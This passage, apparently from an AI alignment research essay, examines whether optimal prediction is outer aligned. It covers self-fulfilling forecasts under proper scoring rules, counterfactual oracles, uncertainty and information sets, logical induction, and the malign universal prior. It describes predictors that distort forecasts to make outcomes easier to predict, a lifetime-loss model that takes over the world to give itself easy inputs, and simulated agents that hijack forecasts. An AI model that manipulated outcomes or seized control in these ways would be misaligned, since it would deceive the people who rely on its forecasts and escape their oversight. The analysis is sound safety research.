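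The fourth case has no labeller. A model such as GPT-3 learns the distribution of a large body of existing text, and people then use it for other purposes. Finnveden notes that, given the prompt "Hi I'm Lukas and…", most of the model's work is to infer what kind of source would have produced those words. The ideal continuation therefore depends on the whole distribution of text. Suppose that 1% of documents are personal introductions, and that 20% of introductions begin with "Hi I'm", compared with 0.1% of other documents. By Bayes' rule, a document with this beginning is an introduction with probability 0.67. If only 0.1% of documents are introductions, the probability falls to 0.17, and the ideal continuation of the same prompt changes.

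With a labeller or a checking program, the evaluator can keep the source of answers fixed and vary only the input. In the fourth case, unlabelled text, each new prompt changes the probabilities the model should assign to possible sources. Finnveden therefore concludes that the evaluator must define a full distribution over all possible inputs and outputs. He considers three ways to obtain it: a universal prior, the judgement of people who had become very good at predicting the text, and quantum randomness.

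### Is prediction a well-defined problem?

One commenter on *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* doubted that the title makes a definite claim because, in their view, prediction is not a well-defined optimisation problem. Even with the loss function fixed, there is no expected loss to minimise until someone specifies a prior. Some more specific tasks are well defined, such as finding the single most probable hypothesis given a certain prior and the data, or the model that minimises squared error plus a stated penalty for complexity. Some of these tasks may be outer aligned and others not.

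If the prior or the penalty counts as part of the objective, a good objective must discourage models that contain agents with their own goals. Excluding such models was supposed to be the task of inner alignment, so choosing a good objective and achieving inner alignment are no longer separate problems.

The commenter also considered the more usual view in machine learning, on which the true target is the average loss on the data the model will be used on, and the training data are only a sample. Prediction is then outer aligned in the sense that a model that correctly predicts what happens does not mislead anyone. But all the difficulty lies in generalizing from the sample to future data. The commenter called Finnveden's claim technically true on this view, but added that "prediction is the whole inner alignment problem".

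Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Finnveden about malign priors and offered a simpler argument. Solomonoff induction is a process of learning, but Hubinger's definition concerns the loss at the optimum, after learning is over. If we take the optimum to be the limit of infinite data, Solomonoff induction is not malign there, whichever universal machine it uses. The danger is that harmful agents take control after a finite amount of data, so the limit never becomes relevant.

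The convergence theorem supports Shah if the source is computable. But it bounds only the total excess loss, so the predictor may still make a late mistake on an important question. Shah's argument shows that the predictor is harmless in the limit, but not while it is still converging.

The limit also requires a distribution from which to draw the infinite data. Shah disliked the phrase "outer aligned at optimum" for this reason. He thought it was unclear how to define optimal performance and that choosing the distribution was especially hard, though he didn't think this affected the classification of malign priors. His doubt is close to the earlier commenter's, because specifying a prior over possible data already specifies a distribution over which to average the loss.

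### When the forecast changes the outcome

In all these definitions the right answer stays put while the predictor forecasts it. Public forecasts can violate this assumption. Suppose that investors read a forecast of a market crash and some of them sell. If the forecaster announces a probability p, the actual probability of a crash becomes

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

Announcing 0.5 makes the probability 0.55, so the forecast is slightly too low. Announcing 0.9 makes it 0.83, so the forecast is too high. The forecast matches the resulting probability only when f(p) = p, which gives p = 0.2/0.3, or about 0.667. Such a self-consistent forecast is a fixed point of f.

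A forecaster who wants the lowest log loss will not announce it. Both parts of the average loss, the entropy and the penalty for inaccuracy, now depend on p.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Entropy (bits) | Penalty for inaccuracy (bits) | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.000 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0 | 0.918 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.795 | 0.007 | 0.802 |
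| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.658 | 0.033 | 0.691 |
| 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.556 | 0.090 | 0.646 |
| 0.99 | 0.893 | 0.491 | 0.233 | 0.724 |

The accurate forecast has a loss of 0.92 bits. Announcing a 0.9 probability of a crash reduces the loss to 0.69 bits, because this makes a crash more likely and the market therefore easier to predict. The lower entropy reduces the loss by 0.26 bits, while the inaccuracy adds 0.03. The loss is lowest when the announced probability is about 0.958, which overstates the probability of a crash and also raises it.

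Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this is the normal case. A scoring rule, such as log loss, is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't influence outcomes. For every such rule, they construct worlds in which the only fixed point is not the best announcement. They also prove that if the rule is twice differentiable and f is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, a best announcement strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point.

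For a forecast with two outcomes and log loss, a short calculation gives the reason. At a fixed point, the slope of the average loss is

−f′(p) · log₂(p/(1 − p))

where f′(p) is the rate at which the actual probability rises with the announced one. In the example this is −0.7 × 1, so raising the announcement from 0.667 by 0.01 saves about 0.007 bits. The slope is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the fixed point is exactly one half. A small departure from honesty has almost no penalty for inaccuracy, since that penalty grows with the square of the error, but it changes the entropy at once.

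There may be no fixed point, or several. If f is continuous, at least one exists, and if f also shrinks every change in the forecast by at least some fixed proportion, as it does in the crash example, there is exactly one. But suppose regulators prevent most crashes whenever the forecast is above 0.5. The probability of a crash might then be 0.8 for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0.1 for higher ones, so no forecast would be accurate.

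Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with three fixed points. A newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and the customers read the newspaper. Under the example's formula for how customers respond, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate once published. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected log loss, 0.47 bits, although the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second. If inaccurate forecasts are also allowed, a forecast of about 0.97 has the lowest expected loss. It makes a bank run about 94% likely and has an expected loss of 0.36 bits, compared with 0.43 bits for the best reassuring forecast.

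Finnveden had already accepted that prediction can be outer misaligned in cases like this. He gives the extreme example of a world that is quite predictable because everyone is dead. He treats the problem as independent of malign priors. If one forecast has the lowest loss, every optimal model gives it, whatever its prior. If several are tied, we can examine each of them without considering which prior the model uses. This seems correct, but it makes his standard less reassuring, because an optimal predictor's inability to deceive protects us only if the forecast it must give is a good one.

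A forecast can also change which questions come later. Suppose a model loses 0.2 bits by answering honestly and then 1 bit on each of the next ten questions, for a total of 10.2 bits. A worse answer would lose 0.5 bits but lead people to ask ten easy questions, on which the model loses 0.1 bits each, for a total of 1.5 bits. The worse answer is then optimal over the model's lifetime, even though answering honestly is optimal for each question taken separately. Shah pointed out that if the goal is to minimize lifetime loss, the best policy may be for the model to take over the world and then give itself inputs whose answers it knows.

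Finnveden prefers to define an optimal model as one that predicts every word correctly. He argues that ordinary supervised learning selects for this, because each time the model gives the worse answer, training makes that answer less likely. Shah tentatively agreed for the simplest training methods, but expected the opposite in some settings, such as when engineers repeatedly adjust the training procedure and keep the versions with the best results. Finnveden's definition also solves only part of the problem, because the forecaster in the crash example gains by exaggerating even if it makes only one forecast.

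### Remedies

Changing the score helps in some cases. Squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and 1 (crash) or 0 (no crash), gives a worse result than log loss in the crash example, where the best announcement becomes a probability of 1. Other rules do better. Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper bound on the inaccuracy of the best announcement. The bound rises with the influence of the forecast and the steepness of the scoring rule, because a steeper rule gives a larger reward for making the outcome predictable. It falls as the rule becomes more sharply curved, because a more curved rule penalizes inaccuracy more. For two outcomes and limited influence, Oesterheld and colleagues design rules whose best announcements are as close as we like to a fixed point. They also prove that this is impossible for more than two outcomes, which rules out a general solution of this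 kind for text, where many words could come next.

Another approach keeps the scoring rule but stops the predictor from accounting for its own influence. Each year's forecaster gives the best forecast for last year's conditions, treating them as fixed. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, it therefore announces last year's actual probability. In the crash example, an initial announcement of 0.3 is followed by 0.41, 0.487 and 0.541. The distance to the fixed point shrinks by 30% each year, and after ten years the announcement is 0.656. Oesterheld and colleagues find that this kind of repeated retraining and several related methods, including prediction markets, lead to fixed points or close to them.

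Retraining rewards accuracy but doesn't choose among accurate forecasts. In the bank example, a first announcement of 0.55 leads over time to 0.1, and a first announcement of 0.65 leads to 0.9, so the bank's fate depends on the starting point. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that one could restrict a system that reports fixed points to situations with a single, desirable fixed point, or hope that it reports good fixed points rather than bad ones. They add that ideally the system would not consider how to influence the world at all.

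Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed the counterfactual oracle for this purpose. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether people read it or it stays hidden. Most forecasts are read and never scored. Occasionally a forecast stays hidden, and the system is scored on it once the outcome is known. Since the system is scored only when its forecast had no influence, it has no reason to exaggerate. Suppose the probability of a crash is 0.3 if no forecast is announced, but 0.41 if investors read a forecast of 0.3. The system reports 0.3 because that is the best forecast for the scored cases, and readers have to allow for their own reaction to it.

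A language model that learns only from text written beforehand is in a similar position, since its predictions cannot affect the text on which they are scored. The difficulty returns when earlier copies of the model wrote some of that text. Johannes Treutlein, who co-wrote the scoring-rule paper, gave simple examples. If we repeatedly train a model to predict one more than its own last number, the predictions rise forever. If the numbers wrap round after 9, the predictions can cycle. He also worried that a model might recognise that its copies reason as it does, choose its output on the assumption that they chose the same, and so pick whichever self-consistent text has the lowest loss.

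Treutlein suggests arranging the models in layers. The lowest layer is trained only on text by humans, and each higher layer only on the output of the layers below it. Every chain of influence then starts with human text, and each layer has a single, definite training distribution. In the crash example, the lowest layer is trained on years without any forecasts and forecasts 0.3. If the next layer is trained on years in which investors read that forecast, it forecasts 0.41, and the one after that forecasts 0.487. Each layer accurately predicts the world that the layer below it helped to make, but not the effect of its own forecast. Training models on internet text in this way would require knowing which earlier models, if any, had contributed to each page.

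## How much should an ideal predictor know, and how uncertain should it be?

If a scan result means cancer in 30% of cases at one hospital and 60% at another, the best forecast depends on whether the forecaster knows which hospital took the scan. In general, a forecast of an uncertain event is best only relative to an information set, the facts we allow the ideal predictor to know when it forecasts.

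### One photograph, three best forecasts

Suppose researchers show people a photograph of a large grey animal and ask whether it is a wolf or a dog. The labellers say "wolf" 70% of the time. For a predictor that knows only the photograph, the best forecast for "wolf" is 0.7, and its average log loss is the entropy:

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits

Suppose that half the labellers are confident and always say "wolf", while the other half are hesitant and say it 40% of the time. The overall share is still 70%. A predictor that knows which kind of labeller is answering loses nothing on the confident ones and 0.97 bits on the hesitant ones, for an average of 0.49 bits. If a labeller's whole physical state fixes the answer, a predictor that knew the state and could work out its consequences would lose nothing.

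| What the predictor knows | Forecast for "wolf" | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| The photograph and the kind of labeller | 1 or 0.4 | 0.49 |
| The labeller's whole physical state, if it fixes the answer | 1 or 0 | 0 |

The forecast of 0.7 is not a mistake that the others correct. No predictor that knows only the photograph can do better.

In general, additional information never raises the lowest achievable expected log loss. Write X for what the predictor already knows, Z for the additional facts and Y for the answer. Then

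H(Y | X, Z) ≤ H(Y | X)

where each side is the average entropy of the answer given those facts. The inequality holds because a predictor that knows Z can always ignore it and forecast as before. The saving is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the informed and uninformed forecasts, averaged over the possible values of Z. It is 0.51 bits for confident labellers and 0.28 for hesitant ones, for an average of 0.40.

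This result holds only on average. When a hesitant labeller says "wolf", the informed predictor loses 1.32 bits and the uninformed one only 0.51. Information can also make a predictor less certain. When it learns that the labeller is hesitant, its expected loss rises from 0.88 bits to 0.97. The information still helps, because if the predictor kept its forecast at 0.7, it would lose 1.25 bits on average with hesitant labellers. The result also assumes that the predictor knows how the new facts bear on the answer. A predictor that confused the two kinds of labeller would do worse than one that knew nothing about them.

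### Four candidate standards

Under the most demanding standard, the ideal predictor knows every fact, including future ones. All its forecasts are 0 or 1 and its loss is zero, so nobody has to decide what the true probabilities are. But a memoriser is then optimal again, and the standard does not define a correct forecast for a photograph that nobody labels, unless there is a fact about what a labeller would have said.

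Under a second standard, the predictor knows everything except the outcomes of chance events. Its forecast for the photograph is the probability of "wolf" given the labeller's exact physical state. That might be 0.999 for one labeller and 0.002 for another, or it might stay near 0.4 for all hesitant labellers if chance events in the brain decide their answers. We need physics to determine which events are matters of chance, and if none are, this predictor is omniscient too.

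A third possibility is to give the predictor only its training data. This is closest to a real model's position, but the data alone do not determine a forecast. If the training data contain ten labels for the photograph, seven of them "wolf", Laplace's rule gives a probability of 8/12, or 0.667, that the next label is "wolf". A forecaster who was initially more confident that labellers split evenly would give a lower probability. The predictor therefore also needs a prior, or some other measure over possible data, such as the quantum branch weights that Finnveden proposes.

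We could instead make the predictor as informed as a person. People have plenty of background knowledge about animals and about each other, so the predictor wouldn't start from nothing. But people know different things, and a person's beliefs are a poor standard for judging a predictor that knows more. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) defines the uncertainty in a belief as the loss that someone who holds it expects from the action they think best. For log loss, this is the entropy of the belief. The action is optimal only under that belief, which may not match reality. Suppose a person who knows only the photograph assigns a probability of 0.7, and a predictor that also knows the labeller is hesitant assigns 0.4. Under the person's belief, the expected loss is 1.15 bits for the predictor's forecast and 0.88 bits for the person's own, so the person would rate the predictor's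 forecast as worse even though it is better.

### Does the choice matter?

In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Finnveden doubted that it matters much whether the ideal predictor of a camera's recording has access to the outcome or only to the best probabilities.

He is right about comparisons between two forecasters. If one loses 5,000 bits on a recording and the other loses 5,400, the difference is 400 bits whichever ideal we measure them against. His argument about malign priors also holds, since it needs only a unique best forecast for each question, and both ideals give one if the forecast doesn't influence the recording.

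Whether the ideal predictor knows chance outcomes in advance affects whether any attainable model counts as optimal. Suppose the camera films a device that shows the result of a truly random coin toss every second. A model that always forecasts 0.5 is optimal if the ideal predictor doesn't know the outcomes in advance. If the ideal predictor does know them, the model falls short by one bit every second, and every other model without foreknowledge falls short by at least that much on average. Hubinger's definition applies only to optimal models, so in that case it covers no model that anyone could build.

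The choice matters more when people act on the forecasts. Suppose customers empty a bank if the forecast probability of a bank run is above one half, and otherwise leave their money in. If nothing else influences the outcome, a confident forecast of a run and a confident forecast of no run both have zero loss. Now suppose events the predictor cannot foresee also influence the outcome, so that a run follows an alarming forecast (one above one half) with probability 0.95 and a calm one with probability 0.1. The best alarming forecast then has an average loss of 0.29 bits and the best calm one 0.47, so the only optimal forecast is one that usually leads to a run. If a run followed a calm forecast with probability 0.02 instead, the best calm forecast would have an average loss of 0.14 bits and would be the only optimal one.

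Finnveden notes that uncertainty about the future will probably break such ties. His remark therefore holds for a camera whose subjects never see the forecasts, but in the bank example the predictor's uncertainty determines which forecast is optimal and whether that forecast is harmful.

### Does a single event have a true probability?

In the wolf example, the percentages were given, but to work out a percentage for a single real event, someone must choose which other events to count. This photograph can be counted among photographs of grey animals, photographs taken in snow or photographs labelled on a Friday, and the share of "wolf" labels may differ in each group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

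Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations of probability besides frequency have their own versions of the reference class problem, including those that define probability as a degree of belief or as a physical tendency. People often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as frequency. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief still has to decide what to base that belief on.

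Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, discusses the risk that a student, Karl, will fail his statistics exam. We might use the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are defensible, but they generally differ because they use different information. Another candidate is the share Karl would fail if he took the exam over and over, but it is hard to see why that should be the risk on his first attempt if each failure damages his confidence and each success improves it. Dawid models this case with an urn that holds one red and one green ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same color. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2, but the long-run share of reds depends on draws that haven't happened yet and could be anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

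Adding more facts does not clearly help. As we describe a person in more detail, fewer people match the description, until only that person is left. Dawid knows of little evidence that the risk would stabilize as we add detail, and with a microscopic description of a coin toss, the probability might go all the way to 0 or 1.

Dawid then starts with a forecaster's individual probabilities, rather than deriving them from groups, and tests them against what happens. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% is right on average but fails if we look only at odd days. His strictest test requires the average forecast to match the share of rainy days in every subset of days that one could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

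If two forecasters use the same information and both meet this condition in the long run, the gap between their forecasts must shrink to zero. The information set therefore nearly determines the right probabilities, but not for any single day, because changing a finite number of forecasts doesn't affect any long-run average. No general method produces forecasts that are sure to meet the condition.

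Two forecasters with different information can give different forecasts and both be right. In the wolf example, a predictor that knows the kind of labeller should forecast 1 or 0.4, depending on the kind, and one that doesn't know should forecast the average, 0.7. Dawid shows that this relation holds in general. Across the cases where the less informed forecaster gives a particular probability, the better informed one's forecasts vary but average that probability in the long run. A forecaster who doesn't know the facts that determine an outcome can therefore legitimately give it a probability between 0 and 1, even in a deterministic world. Dawid refuses to judge forecasters by how close they come to the "objective" risks of individuals, because he thinks such risks don't exist.

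Finite data can settle large disagreements between predictors. Suppose that for each of 1,000 photographs, one predictor gives the label "wolf" a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.4. If labellers say "wolf" for 690 of the photographs, the second predictor is wrong about the group, but the count does not show which predictor is more accurate on any one photograph.

A related approach from computer science requires only that nobody can tell the forecasts from the truth. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) suppose that each person has a true probability of some outcome, such as surviving for five years, and that the outcome is drawn from it. Observed outcomes cannot show whether the true probabilities are values such as 0.3 or only 0 and 1. They therefore compare two sets of records, one with the real outcomes and one with outcomes drawn at random using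 the predictor's probabilities. The predictor passes if every test in a chosen collection gives a positive result equally often on both sets, up to a small error ε. Tests may use only the records, or also the predictions, or they may query the predictor about other people or read its code. For the last two kinds of test, Dwork and colleagues show that, under plausible assumptions about computational difficulty, the predictor must sometimes be far more complex than the tests.

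The choice of tests plays the same role here as the information set does for Dawid. If we allowed every mathematically possible test, the predictor would have to match Nature's probabilities to within ε on average, including any that are 0 or 1. That standard is definite, but nobody could check whether a predictor meets it without already knowing Nature's probabilities.

### Chance and ignorance

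Machine learning researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. On the usual account, more data can remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. This seems to suggest that an ideal predictor should have only aleatoric uncertainty.

The wolf example shows why the rule is incomplete. Of the 0.88 bits, 0.40 disappear when the predictor learns the kind of labeller, so we might call these ignorance and the other 0.49 chance. (The parts don't sum exactly because of rounding.) But some or all of the 0.49 bits may disappear when the predictor learns the labeller's physical state. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible for a fixed set of features, but measuring additional features can reduce it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes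 two kinds of aleatoric uncertainty. A die roll is random only relative to a model that ignores the die's exact motion, whereas some physical theories contain randomness that no further detail would remove.

Defining ignorance as whatever more training data would remove might keep the split, but Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this conflicts with the standard measure of ignorance, which is how much uncertainty would vanish for someone who knew the hidden facts. In Young's example, all the training questions are of type A, and their answers are independent coin tosses. The test question is of type B, and its answer is a hidden bit that has no effect on type A answers. However many type A answers the predictor sees, it remains one bit uncertain about the test question. All of this uncertainty is ignorance by the standard measure, because knowing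 the hidden bit would remove it, but none of it is ignorance by the training-data definition, even though a single type B answer would remove it.

The same situation can arise with labellers. If each labeller answers once, anonymously, a million answers that are 70% "wolf" fit a mix of confident and hesitant labellers exactly as well as a population where everybody says "wolf" 70% of the time. Collecting more single answers would never distinguish the two populations, but asking each person twice would, if their two answers are independent. Both answers would be "wolf" for 58% of people in the mixed population and 49% in the uniform one. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people who label emotions. Some of their disagreement persists however many labellers we add, but a different procedure for collecting the labels might reduce it.

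Young also shows that an observation can turn chance into ignorance. Suppose we toss two fair coins. Knowing the first wouldn't help us predict the second, so our one bit of uncertainty about the second counts as chance. If a sensor then reports whether the coins match, we are still one bit uncertain about the second, but knowing the first would now settle it, so the same bit counts as ignorance. This doesn't contradict the result about information, since the observation reclassifies the bit without raising the total uncertainty.

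Definitions of ignorance also conflict. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes a predictor with two remaining hypotheses, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. The predictor's ignorance is at its maximum if ignorance means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many remain. The same article considers a chatbot whose uncertainty looks irreducible given the conversation so far, but reducible if it asks the user a follow-up question. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen concluded that modellers choose whether to label an uncertainty reducible, and use the label to show others which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

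A single information set determines an ideal predictor's forecast and its expected loss. Separating the loss due to chance from the loss due to ignorance requires comparing that information set with a richer one. There is a natural place to stop adding facts only if physics contains irreducible chance.

### Uncertainty about what already follows

A predictor can have all the relevant facts and still be unsure of the answer. For example, the definition of π determines its 10^100th decimal digit, but nobody can carry out the calculation. A sensible person would give each possible digit a probability of 0.1 and expect a log loss of 3.32 bits when the true digit appears. Uncertainty about what follows from known facts is called logical uncertainty.

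Bayesian theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematical truths. In the standard picture, a proposition's probability is the total weight of the possible worlds in which it is true. The number 91 is divisible by 7 in every possible world, so that proposition must have probability 1, and so must every other mathematical truth, however hard it is to prove. A Bayesian who gives a provable statement a probability of 0.1 is incoherent. The result about information doesn't account for this uncertainty either, because it compares predictors that know different facts, whereas the person and the ideal predictor know the same definition of π and differ only in how much they can compute.

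By definition, an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about such digits. (Finnveden's example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, which is a problem for his quantum proposal.) But for predictors with limited computing power, we still want to distinguish reasonable forecasts from foolish ones. Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which half of a population is certain to have some outcome and the other half is certain not to, but no efficient computation can tell the two halves apart. The best feasible forecast is then 1/2 for everyone, whereas an unlimited predictor would give each person 0 or 1.

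In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a general standard for this problem, called logical induction. They treat a reasoner's current probability for a mathematical statement as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A separate process proves more and more theorems, while traders, which are programs that must run reasonably fast, try to exploit mistakes in the prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

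This condition alone guarantees many kinds of good behavior. Suppose a share in a statement costs $0.30 and a share in its negation costs $0.50. A trader can buy both for $0.80 and is sure to receive $1, so a market that kept offering such prices would lose money without limit. In the long run, the two prices must therefore sum to $1. If the market kept pricing the statement "this digit of π is a 7" at $0.20 for later and later digits, a trader could sell those shares and earn about $0.10 on each, as long as a tenth of the digits are 7s. If no fast method predicts the digits any better, the prices must approach $0.10. Once the proof process reaches a digit, the price of the statement about it must go to $0 or $1.

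Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the condition, so a logical inductor is computable, though far too slow to use. Their guarantees concern the long run and don't determine the right probability for a given statement on a given day. Different logical inductors may assign different probabilities for a long time, much as universal priors based on different machines do. Logical induction therefore doesn't define a unique ideal forecast, though it does give a limited reasoner a coherent way to be uncertain about mathematics.

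### How much does predicting text require?

Predicting text written by people can require both more information and more computation than its writers had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a person who invents a string of nonsense words. Inventing them takes no skill, but a mind that heard all but the last word and gave that word a probability of 20% would need a remarkable understanding of the speaker. Its loss on the word would be 2.32 bits, compared with about 20 bits for a forecaster who spread its probability evenly over a million possible words. Prediction can also take more computation than writing. Someone who writes a large number followed by its prime factors may have started with the factors and multiplied them, which is easy, but a predictor that reads the number first has to factor it to predict the rest.

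The best possible text predictor would far exceed human ability, but its output wouldn't necessarily be true, because it predicts what people write, including their errors. Given the words "People use only", a good predictor gives a high probability to "ten percent of their brains", because many writers have repeated this myth. Even a predictor that knew the cure for a disease would give it a low probability after the words "The cure is" if nobody who writes such sentences knows it. Prompts don't easily solve this problem. In existing text, a page that claims to come from a medical textbook of 2090 is probably fiction, so the predictor would probably continue it as fiction.

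A predictor that has only the text may be unable to determine the truth, rather than withholding it. Many different histories could have produced the same text, and computing power alone cannot always identify the right one.

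## Can a universal prior be the true distribution?

A universal prior at least gives a definite weight to each of the many histories that could have produced the same text. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* proposes three ways to define optimal prediction of unlabelled text. The first uses these weights by conditioning a universal prior on the finite training data and treating the result as the true distribution. Finnveden mentions that the prior could be the one that belongs to a simple programming language such as Python, or the "true" prior from which our universe was drawn, "if that's coherent".

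He rejects the proposal because he accepts an argument that simulated agents could control some of the prior's forecasts. Other writers dispute that argument. The idea of a true prior for the universe is also problematic, because it is unclear what process could have drawn the universe from it.

### A forecast for every prompt

Write D for the training data, x for a prompt and y for a continuation. After conditioning on D, the "true" probability of y is

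P(y | D, x) = ξ(Dxy) / ξ(Dx)

where ξ is the universal mixture and Dxy is the training data followed by the prompt and the continuation. For every finite string there is a program that prints it, so ξ(Dx) is never zero. The formula therefore gives a forecast for any prompt, even one in a language that nobody speaks. On ordinary machines, sources that generalise get nearly all the weight, because a program that stores a billion words letter by letter is much longer than one that compresses them with the help of grammar and common knowledge.

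In Solomonoff's theory, the universal prior ξ is a belief, and the convergence theorem compares it with a separate true distribution, μ. Finnveden's first proposal uses ξ itself as the true distribution. A Solomonoff predictor that uses the same machine is then ideal by definition, however little data it has seen, and no later event can show that it was wrong.

The choice of machine matters more when the universal prior is itself the true distribution, because each machine then defines a different truth. If the true distribution were separate, an awkward machine would only delay learning. Suppose that two sources fit the training text equally well but disagree about a prompt that never occurs in it. The first gives a certain continuation a probability of 0.6, and the second gives it 0.05. On machine A the first source has a program ten bits shorter than the second, and on machine B the second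 has a program ten bits shorter than the first. On each machine, the source with the shorter program gets 1,024 times the weight of the other, so the true probability of the continuation is 0.599 on machine A and 0.051 on machine B. A model that matches A's distribution exactly has an excess loss of about one bit on this prompt when measured against B's distribution.

Ten bits is little more than one character of code, so two ordinary programming languages could easily differ by this much. Neth notes that different priors converge as data increase, but here the training data are fixed. Choosing Python would settle the matter, but the choice would be arbitrary.

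### How simulated agents could influence the forecasts

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that a universal prior may be "malign", meaning that agents with their own goals could control its forecasts at important moments. Xu (2020) explains the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, using the example of predicting what a person will type next.

A program could make this prediction by simulating the person and the room, the Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, and then reading off the typing. A universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so the program that simulates the universe may get the most weight, because the laws and starting conditions of a universe can be shorter to describe than everything in a room. Most of that program would then be instructions for finding one person's typing in the universe.

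Xu adds a fourth kind of program, which simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Those inhabitants find the typing, so the program doesn't need instructions for finding it. To show how an indirect program can be the shortest one, Xu invents a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quoted text. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add a short command that runs it.

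The other universe could be very simple. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers who compete to write short code have fitted the game into 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could describe a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and that 2 bytes could describe a rule for reading one cell as output. The total is about 16 bytes, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. The guess about the starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate, since nobody has found such a pattern.

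Agents in such a universe could discover that its laws are simple and that it therefore has weight in universal priors. They could work out which cells a short program would read as output and take control of them. Then they could look for people who use a universal prior to make important decisions, and write to the cells the data those people have already seen, followed by a forecast that leads to the decision the agents want.

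The agents gain an advantage by choosing their targets. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine on which the agents' own universe has a short description, and that about one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. By ignoring everything else, the agents can concentrate their weight by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, which is equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length. A program that only runs our physics doesn't favor important decisions, so it needs those bits to specify which data to output.

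A small difference in program length can decide the forecast. Suppose an honest program and the agents' program have both predicted all the data so far, but the honest program assigns probability 0.9 to a proposed bridge staying up and the agents' program assigns 0.1. If the agents' program is 5 bits shorter, it has 32 times the weight, and the combined forecast is 0.12. If it is 5 bits longer, the combined forecast is 0.88. If the conditioned prior is the true distribution, 0.12 is the correct probability in the first case and a model that assigns 0.9 is wrong, although we would ordinarily call 0.12 a bad forecast and blame the prior.

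### Objections to the argument

Xu argues that a program which predicts well and later misleads us need not be longer than one which only predicts well, because it needs no instruction to switch. It contains the laws of a simple universe, and the agents who evolve there decide when to mislead us.

Agents in different universes may also want different things, so their influence might cancel out. But weight falls exponentially with program length, so one simple universe may outweigh all the others that care about a given decision. Xu suggests that if a hundred universes have equal weight, each could act with 1% probability and otherwise leave the decision to the others.

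The agents' limited computing resources raise a harder problem. Their simulations use resources that they could use for something else. A universal prior ignores running time, so the agents can influence someone who uses one, even though their program has to run a whole universe before it outputs anything. But they live in a computable universe, so they cannot compute a universal prior or exactly simulate anyone who uses one. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such an approximation would favor programs that finish quickly, so the agents would have little influence over those people.

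A defender can answer that exact simulation is unnecessary. An expert on a government panel can guess, without simulating the government, what will make ministers trust one adviser over another. So influence is sometimes possible without simulation, but nobody has worked out how accurate the agents' guesses would need to be.

### Which program is shorter?

The argument depends mainly on whether the agents' program is shorter than the honest one. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the world that uses the prior Predictoria and the world that simulates it Adversaria. Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, which assumes that both worlds have the same laws of physics and that neither universe branches:

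Real Predictoria: laws + Predictoria's starting conditions + pointer to the planet

Simulated Predictoria: laws + Adversaria's starting conditions + pointer to the simulation

Each term is a length in bits, and a pointer describes where in the universe to find the data. Adversaria's computers and plans add nothing to the second program's length, because they arise when the program runs the laws forward. The two programs may therefore be about equally long. Wei Dai concludes that if Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, their combined weight is far greater than that of the real planet.

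Running a trillion simulations increases their total weight only if the pointer to each simulation is as short as the pointer to the planet. Numbering a trillion items takes about 40 bits. If the program must first locate Adversaria's computers and then select a simulation by number, each simulation has about a trillionth of the weight it would have had alone, and all of them together have no more weight than a single simulation would.

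Wyeth at first thought the agents had no advantage, because their program must also specify which planet to simulate. Wyeth dropped this view because Solomonoff's theory places the predictor outside the world it predicts. Under the prior, the data could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so an honest program needs bits to specify that they come from sensors attached to a computer or a brain. Adversaria's agents look only for decision makers, so their program doesn't need extra bits for most of this information. Wyeth is unsure whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe Adversaria.

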